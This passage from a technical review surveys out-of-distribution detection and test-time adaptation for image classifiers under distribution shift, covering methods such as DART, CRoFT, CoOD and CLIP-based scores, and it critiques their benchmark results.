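| Tent with ROSETTA | 37.3% | 64.0% | 88.5% | 48.0% | 57.4% | 95.1% |

On ImageNet-C, ROSETTA raised accuracy by 20 points over the unadapted network, but the detector still accepted 95% of novel inputs, the same share as random scoring would. Using new statistics alone gave most of the accuracy gain and the lowest FPR95. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) benchmarked four methods, including UniEnt and the filter from Lee, Das and colleagues. They similarly found that current methods struggle to balance accuracy with detection and filter novel inputs imperfectly.

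One response is to sort known inputs from novel ones more accurately. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) combines similarity to the class weights with an uncertainty score based on the strength of a Dirichlet distribution. The method also pulls the features of suspected known inputs towards class averages and pushes those of suspected novel inputs away. On CIFAR-10-C, it reached 84.5% accuracy with an FPR95 of 13.6%, compared with a much worse 37.3% for UniEnt. Its FPR95 was far higher on Tiny-ImageNet-C, at 81.1% with a ResNet-50 and 95.4% with a vision transformer.

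*On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training* (2023) argues that leaving novel inputs out of the updates doesn't guarantee good separation from known ones, so it adds prototypes to represent the novel inputs. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) widens the gap in entropy between known and unknown samples when the data combine several modalities, such as video and sound.

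### Tracking two prototypes without changing the network

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents DART, a method that adapts only the detector and leaves the network unchanged. DART relies on fog affecting every object in view. The features of known and new classes both move, but the researchers found that a straight line in feature space still separates the two groups well.

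DART tracks that line with two prototypes, one for the average known input and one for the average novel input. It starts by splitting the first batch by maximum softmax probability and averaging the features of each half. If $d_{\text{known}}$ and $d_{\text{novel}}$ are an image's distances from the two prototypes, its detection score is

$$S(x) = \frac{d_{\text{novel}}(x)}{d_{\text{known}}(x) + d_{\text{novel}}(x)}.$$

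An image 3 units from the known prototype and 6 from the novel one scores 0.67. For each new batch, DART then

- scores the images and splits them at the threshold that best separates the scores into two groups;
- drops images unusually far from their prototype and averages the rest of each group;
- moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards its group's new average.

Suppose known images average 10 on some feature and novel ones average 4, and thickening fog gradually lowers both by 6. The known images now average 4, as the novel ones did at first, so a detector with fixed reference points would reject them. DART's prototypes move down with the two groups. They can also adjust when the direction from one group to the other changes.

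DART averages the scores from several layers, because noise tends to do more damage in later layers and some blurs tend to do more in earlier ones. Every tenth batch, it checks whether the "known" and "novel" prototypes have been swapped. It swaps them back if the "known" prototype is much further than the "novel" one from the average features of images with a high softmax probability.

The researchers tested DART on ImageNet with five datasets of new classes, applying the same 15 severe corruptions to inputs from known and new classes. ODIN, one of the ordinary detectors, alters each image slightly and rescales the logits before taking the top probability.

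| Score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | FPR95, clean | FPR95, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.9% | 72.8% | 44.6% | 71.6% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% | 38.3% | 68.9% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% | 60.8% | 59.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.6% | 26.3% | 79.2% | 97.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 75.9% | 37.8% | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% | 16.0% | 19.2% |

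Corruption lowered the AUROC of maximum softmax probability by 14 points, and the two distance scores, which compare images with the training data, fell well below chance. DART's AUROC fell by seven points, but its FPR95 on corrupted images was still lower than that of any ordinary detector on clean images.

Part of this advantage comes from DART learning from batches in which half the images are novel, while most of the other detectors score each image separately. DART has less of an advantage over OODD, which also learns from test images. On CIFAR-100-C, OODD had the better AUROC (83.6% against 77.7%), and DART had a slightly better FPR95 (52.7% against 54.4%). DART's results also depend on which dataset the novel images come from. On ImageNet, it wrongly accepted 2.6% of corrupted texture images but 68.9% of corrupted ImageNet-O images.

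Like other post-hoc detectors, DART changes only detection, so it can't correct the label of a snowy car that the classifier calls a truck.

#### Batches with few novel inputs

The main tests use equal numbers of known and novel inputs, but a vehicle will usually see far more cars than deer. In a separate test with plants and animals from iNaturalist as the novel inputs, DART's AUROC fell from 96.5% when half of each batch was novel to 93.9% at a fifth and 70.3% at a tenth. When few images are novel, the split can put many known ones in the "novel" group and pull that group's prototype towards them.

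Lee, Yang and colleagues largely fixed this by starting with five balanced batches and moving the prototypes more slowly afterwards. AUROC was then 96.2% when 10% of inputs were novel and 89.2% when 1% were. But engineers may struggle to build the balanced batches because they need a supply of novel inputs, and a newly deployed vehicle may not see a deer for weeks.

DART also depends on known and novel inputs undergoing similar shifts. When the known images had the most severe corruption and the novel ones the mildest, its AUROC fell to 0.3%, meaning that it almost always scored known images as more novel than the novel ones. The researchers suspect that the known images then had lower softmax probabilities than the novel ones, so the check for swapped prototypes failed. They think such a difference in corruption is unlikely when all the inputs come from the same environment. But fog obscures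 distant objects more than near ones, so a deer close to the camera could look much clearer than the cars behind it.

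## Whether pretrained image–text models ease the conflict

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from one labelled collection, so a snowy car was unlike anything in their training data. CLIP and similar models train an image encoder and a text encoder together on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, as *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. A collection that large almost certainly includes cars in snow, but it also includes deer, which makes it harder to test whether the model can detect something new.

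### Classifying by comparing an image with class names

Engineers write a short text for each known class, such as "a photo of a car", and the text encoder turns it into a feature vector $t_k$. The image encoder turns the image into a vector $z(x)$ in the same space. The logits are the cosine similarities $s_k(x)$ between the image and each text, divided by a temperature $\tau$:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}, \qquad S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x).$$

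The model predicts the class whose text is most similar to the image. The standard detection score, maximum concept matching (MCM), is the same as maximum softmax probability.

Suppose a sunny car has similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 to "car", "truck" and "bus", and a deer has 0.23, 0.22 and 0.21. At a temperature of 0.01, their top probabilities are 95% and 67%. If snow lowers all three of the car's similarities by 0.06, its top probability is still 95%. But its negative energy falls from 28.1 to 22.1, below the deer's 23.4, so the energy score would now rank the deer as more familiar.

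*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that known and novel images often have similar logits on average, but that known images have a larger gap between the top logit and the rest. Its score, LogitGap, averages that gap over the highest logits. In the example, the score is 4.5 for the car, with or without snow, and 1.5 for the deer. On ImageNet against three sets of new classes, LogitGap's FPR95 averaged 75.2%, compared with 78.8% for MCM and 81.6% for energy.

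### What pretraining gives before any fine-tuning

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *CRoFT* that CLIP correctly labelled 96.1% of the images in PACS, a benchmark of artistic styles, without any training on it. SCONE reached 86.4% on unfamiliar styles in PACS, with a different network and far less training data. CLIP still makes many errors on harder shifts. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that its accuracy averages 57.1% on four shifted versions of ImageNet.

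A change of style also seems to harm detection less in these models than in ordinary classifiers. *ΔEnergy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treated 400 ImageNet classes as known and the other 600 as novel. With clean known images, MCM had an AUROC of 85.8% and an FPR95 of 53.3%. With shifted known images, including renditions and sketches, these worsened to 75.7% and 70.3%. That is a large drop, but the ordinary ImageNet networks described earlier fell below 50% AUROC on renditions and sketches.

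Pretraining helps much less with new classes that resemble known ones. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) report an AUROC of 90.5% for MCM on easy novel images, but only 63.7% on two difficult sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. An ordinary ImageNet classifier averaged 76.0% on the same two sets in OpenOOD v1.5. The two papers combine the sets differently, but that alone probably doesn't explain a 12-point gap. CLIP was trained on a wider range of images, but not specifically to distinguish ImageNet's thousand classes.

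### CRoFT fine-tunes for both aims

Engineers usually fine-tune CLIP on a few labelled images per class. CoOp, a common method, keeps both encoders fixed and replaces the words "a photo of a" with learned vectors. CRoFT instead adds one linear layer, called an adapter, after each frozen encoder. It trains the adapters with

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{shift}} + \lambda_2 \big(L_{\text{energy}}(\text{clean}) + L_{\text{energy}}(\text{generated})\big).$$

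The first term is the ordinary classification loss. For the second, a small generator produces altered image features that differ as much as possible from the originals while still getting the right label, and the adapters learn to classify them. The third is meant to help detection:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\lVert \nabla_\theta E(x_i) \big\rVert^2.$$

This penalises the slope of the energy with respect to the adapter weights $\theta$. The slope is zero where the energy of known images is lowest, so a small slope serves as a stand-in for low energy. The stand-in is imperfect because the slope is also zero at a maximum or on a plateau.

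Their argument that the same term improves accuracy under shift concerns curvature, which means how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. Earlier work had linked similar curvature across domains, such as photographs and sketches, to better generalisation. The classification loss for one image is

$$-\langle z(x), t_y\rangle + \log\sum_k e^{\langle z(x), t_k\rangle}.$$

The first part is linear in each adapter, so its curvature depends only on the frozen features. The second part is the negative energy. If its curvature is negligible, and shifted images have frozen features close to those of clean ones, the whole loss has nearly the same curvature in both domains.

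Most of the argument depends on that "if", because a small slope doesn't imply small curvature. For example, $w^2$ has zero slope at $w = 0$, but its second derivative there is 2. The paper states low curvature in both the training and shifted domains as a condition and doesn't derive it from the energy term.

The experiments used the same kind of split, with 400 known and 600 novel ImageNet classes, and used energy as the detection score. These results are for 16 training images per class. Tip-Adapter-F, a competing method, adjusts CLIP's output using a trainable store of features from the training images.

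| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 58.4% | 75.6% | 77.3% |
| CoOp | 82.3% | 61.3% | 77.8% | 73.4% |
| CLIP-Adapter | 78.7% | 59.0% | 76.0% | 79.7% |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 82.3% | 62.5% | 71.7% | 82.9% |
| CRoFT | 82.5% | 62.9% | 87.2% | 52.0% |

CRoFT's advantage is almost entirely in detection, since several rivals come within two points of its accuracy on shifted inputs. Tip-Adapter-F shows the familiar conflict. As the number of training images per class rose from 1 to 32, its shifted accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.8%, but its detection worsened, with FPR95 rising from 79.6% to 85.9%. CoOp improved on both measures over the same range, so fine-tuning on known classes doesn't always weaken detection.

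With 32 images per class on ImageNet, removing the energy term lowered CRoFT's accuracy on shifted inputs by 0.3 points. On VLCS, a benchmark built from four collections of photographs, accuracy fell further, from 80.2% to 77.6%. These results give some support to the claim that a detection objective also helps generalisation, but the size of the benefit varies a lot.

### How much of CRoFT's gain depends on the score

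The known images in the detection test of CRoFT's main table were probably clean, although the caption describes them as shifted. Unmodified CLIP has an FPR95 of 77.3% in that test. This is closer to the 76.7% that *ΔEnergy* reports with the same detection score for clean known images than to the 83.9% it reports for shifted ones.

In that later paper, Zhu and colleagues retested CRoFT with shifted known images, mostly using MCM instead of energy. The next table gives their results, except for the accuracy without fine-tuning, which comes from the CRoFT paper.

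| Fine-tuning | Shifted accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 75.7% | 70.3% |
| CoOp | 61.4% | 72.9% | 73.2% |
| GalLoP | 61.8% | 57.0% | 91.2% |
| CRoFT | 62.8% | 76.3% | 69.8% |
| EBM | 63.3% | 81.9% | 65.9% |

CRoFT keeps its gain in accuracy, but its detection is now about the same as that of unmodified CLIP. GalLoP learns several prompts and uses a score that is also based on parts of the image. It had the best clean accuracy in the comparison (84.5%) but by far the worst detection.

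On PACS and VLCS, untouched CLIP scored with MCM detected new classes much better than CLIP fine-tuned with CRoFT, and it needed no training. Averaged over six pairings of known and novel datasets, untouched CLIP had an FPR95 of 27.2% with MCM and 61.5% with energy. CRoFT had 56.5% with MCM, and 40.0% in its own paper with the better of energy and nearest-neighbour distance. CRoFT did raise accuracy on VLCS by about four or five points. The later paper suggests that adapters on both encoders may cause CLIP to lose some general knowledge.

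EBM, the method that paper proposes, learns only the prompt. It trains the model to match images to their classes using only the features that contribute most to the match. The detection score, ΔEnergy, is the rise in energy when the highest similarity is reset to zero. This is almost exactly $-\log(1 - p_{\max})$, so it ranks images as MCM would at the same temperature. The experiments average the results of resetting the top two similarities in turn, which changes the ranking. With this score, CLIP without fine-tuning already had an FPR95 of 67.2% on the ImageNet test, so fine-tuning with EBM contributed only about one point of the improvement in detection, but it raised accuracy on shifted inputs by almost five points.

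### Four examples can be worse than one

Liang and colleagues also tested ID-like prompt learning, which makes outliers from the training images and learns prompts for both these outliers and the known classes. Its FPR95 was higher with four training images per class than with one.

| Known classes | Images to reject | One image per class | Four images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Shifted images of known classes | 67.8% | 78.0% |
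| ImageNet | New classes | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | New classes | 65.1% | 58.9% |

To explain the first row, they hypothesise that fine-tuned CLIP generalises so strongly that it becomes overconfident and accepts images it should reject, but they don't measure confidence separately to test this. The images to reject in that row are sketches, renditions and difficult photographs of *known* classes. Under the definitions used here, a detector should accept those images, so the rise from 67.8% to 78.0% could be an improvement if the labels are right.

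The second row is better evidence of a problem because its images do belong to new classes. But the effect reverses on ImageNet-100, and CoOp improved slightly in all three tests. The choice of training images may also have affected the results, since there were so few. Overconfidence is a plausible explanation for one method's result on one dataset, but these tests don't establish a general rule about fine-tuning.

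### Changing class and style separately

Noda and colleagues built two benchmarks, ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X, that separate the effects of class and style. ImageNet-X divides ImageNet into 500 known and 500 novel classes, with closely related classes placed in different groups. Dalmatians, for example, are known and Great Pyrenees are novel. ImageNet-FS-X keeps that division and adds corrupted photographs, renditions and newly collected photographs to both groups, so a detector can't succeed by treating an unusual style as a sign of a new class.

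| Method | Fine-tuned | AUROC, ImageNet-X | AUROC, ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | No | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| NegLabel | No | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| CLIPN | No | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| CoOp | Yes | 76.6% | 69.4% |
| NegPrompt | Yes | 81.0% | 75.1% |

All nine methods in the study lost between 3.7 and 7.3 points when the styles varied, so pretraining hadn't made them fully robust to changes in style. The researchers conclude that fine-tuned methods lose more, because they become biased towards the style of their training images. The evidence for this is slight. The average loss was 5.9 points with fine-tuning and 5.3 without, and CLIPN, which isn't fine-tuned on the known classes, had the largest loss.

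A clearer conflict appears in their test on iWildCam, a set of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The shifted images come from different camera locations, and the novel inputs are photographs of other species or with no animal. CLIP without further training labelled 14.7% of the shifted images correctly and had an AUROC of 76.4% with MCM. CoOp raised accuracy to 41.4% but lowered AUROC to 71.4%. LoCoOp, which adds a detection objective to CoOp, had 43.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 65.5%.

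On satellite images, however, CoOp improved both measures: accuracy rose from 22.6% to 39.5% and AUROC from 52.8% to 56.4%. Both AUROC values are close to chance, so there was little detection ability to lose.

### Checking an object's parts

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to make CLIP less sensitive to style without retraining it. A language model first lists the visible parts of each known class, such as the handle and body of a basket. Their detector, CoOD, then

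- finds each part in the image and blurs everything else;
- multiplies the probability of the class by the average probability of its parts;
- adds a second score for how well the parts' appearance and layout match those in stored training images.

A sketch of a basket still has a handle in the right place, while a cup has its handle on the side.

The hardest style test for CoOD used 314 known classes and 686 novel ones. Every known image came from a shifted version of ImageNet, while the novel images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a detector that favored familiar styles would do worse. CoOD had an AUROC of 79.6% and an FPR95 of 58.1%, compared with 66.3% and 80.0% for MCM. A faster version that uses the list of parts but doesn't locate them had 68.3% and 80.2%, so most of the gain must come from locating the parts and checking their layout.

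CoOD's advantage is smaller on photographs of 104 known kinds of object from odd angles and in cluttered rooms, where it had an FPR95 of 23.9%, against 26.0% for plain energy. It also processes only 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for MCM, and that slowness would be a serious problem in a moving car. The tests measure only detection, not how often CLIP labels the accepted images correctly.

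DART, the detector that tracks two prototypes at test time, also works on a frozen CLIP. Lee, Yang and colleagues found that its AUROC was 12.1 points higher than the best rival's on heavily corrupted images and 2.5 points higher on clean ones. The larger gain under corruption suggests that CLIP's features still separate known from novel images when the images are corrupted, and that fixed scores don't use this separation.

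### Larger models and image captions

A larger model doesn't always detect new classes better. When Liu, Chang and colleagues replaced the usual CLIP with a larger version, ViT-L/14, MCM's FPR95 on ImageNet rose from 37.6% to 37.8%, while CoOD's fell from 18.6% to 13.0%. These figures cover detection on clean known images. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* tests newer models such as SigLIP, but compares their accuracy rather than their detection of new classes. Together, the two sets of results can't show whether any one larger model improves on both measures.

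*T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) aims for both accuracy on shifted inputs and detection of new classes, using standard-sized CLIP models and a sequence of photographs that changes over the years. Its detector combines four comparisons between the test image, its caption and the known classes. When the novel images came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, its FPR95 was 17.4% early in the sequence and 20.5% late, compared with 31.1% and 39.3% for MCM. But training adjusts only two weights in the detection score, so it leaves CLIP's labels, and therefore its accuracy on shifted images, unchanged. The detector also needs a caption for every image, which a car's camera doesn't supply.

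### When the model has already seen the "new" class

A deer is new to a network trained only on vehicles because the training set contained no deer, but it is new to CLIP only because "deer" was left off the list of class names. It is also unclear which styles are new to CLIP. *OODBench* (2026) defines covariate shift for image–text models as an image that has a known label but deviates significantly from the training data. That is hard to check against hundreds of millions of captioned images, which probably include many sketches and paintings.

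High accuracy on sketches may therefore reflect sketches in the pretraining data rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar styles. Detection results probably also overstate how well the model detects new classes. If CLIP learned from captions what deer look like, their features should lie far from those of cars. But CLIP has not learned to separate objects that were absent from its pretraining data, so their features may fall among those of a known class, as the dogs' features fell among the cats' in the small network described earlier.

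Comparisons between methods on the same CLIP model are safer because the methods share its pretraining. Even these comparisons can favour methods that rely on what CLIP has already learned. CSP, for example, supplies extra names for things outside the known classes. It did better than MCM on the easy novel images in Liu, Chang and colleagues' tests, with an FPR95 of 22.3% against 37.6%, but worse on the 600 held-out ImageNet classes in *ΔEnergy*, with 68.5% against 53.3%.

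The overlap mostly helps engineers. An engineer who expects deer on the road can add "deer" to the list of classes and let CLIP classify them, which turns a detection problem into an ordinary classification one. Objects that nobody thought to list remain difficult, especially if they are missing from the pretraining data. The poor results on satellite images may be due to thin coverage in that data, although the categories are also hard to tell apart. A cleaner test would use objects that first appeared after the pretraining images were collected, photographed in both ordinary and unusual conditions.
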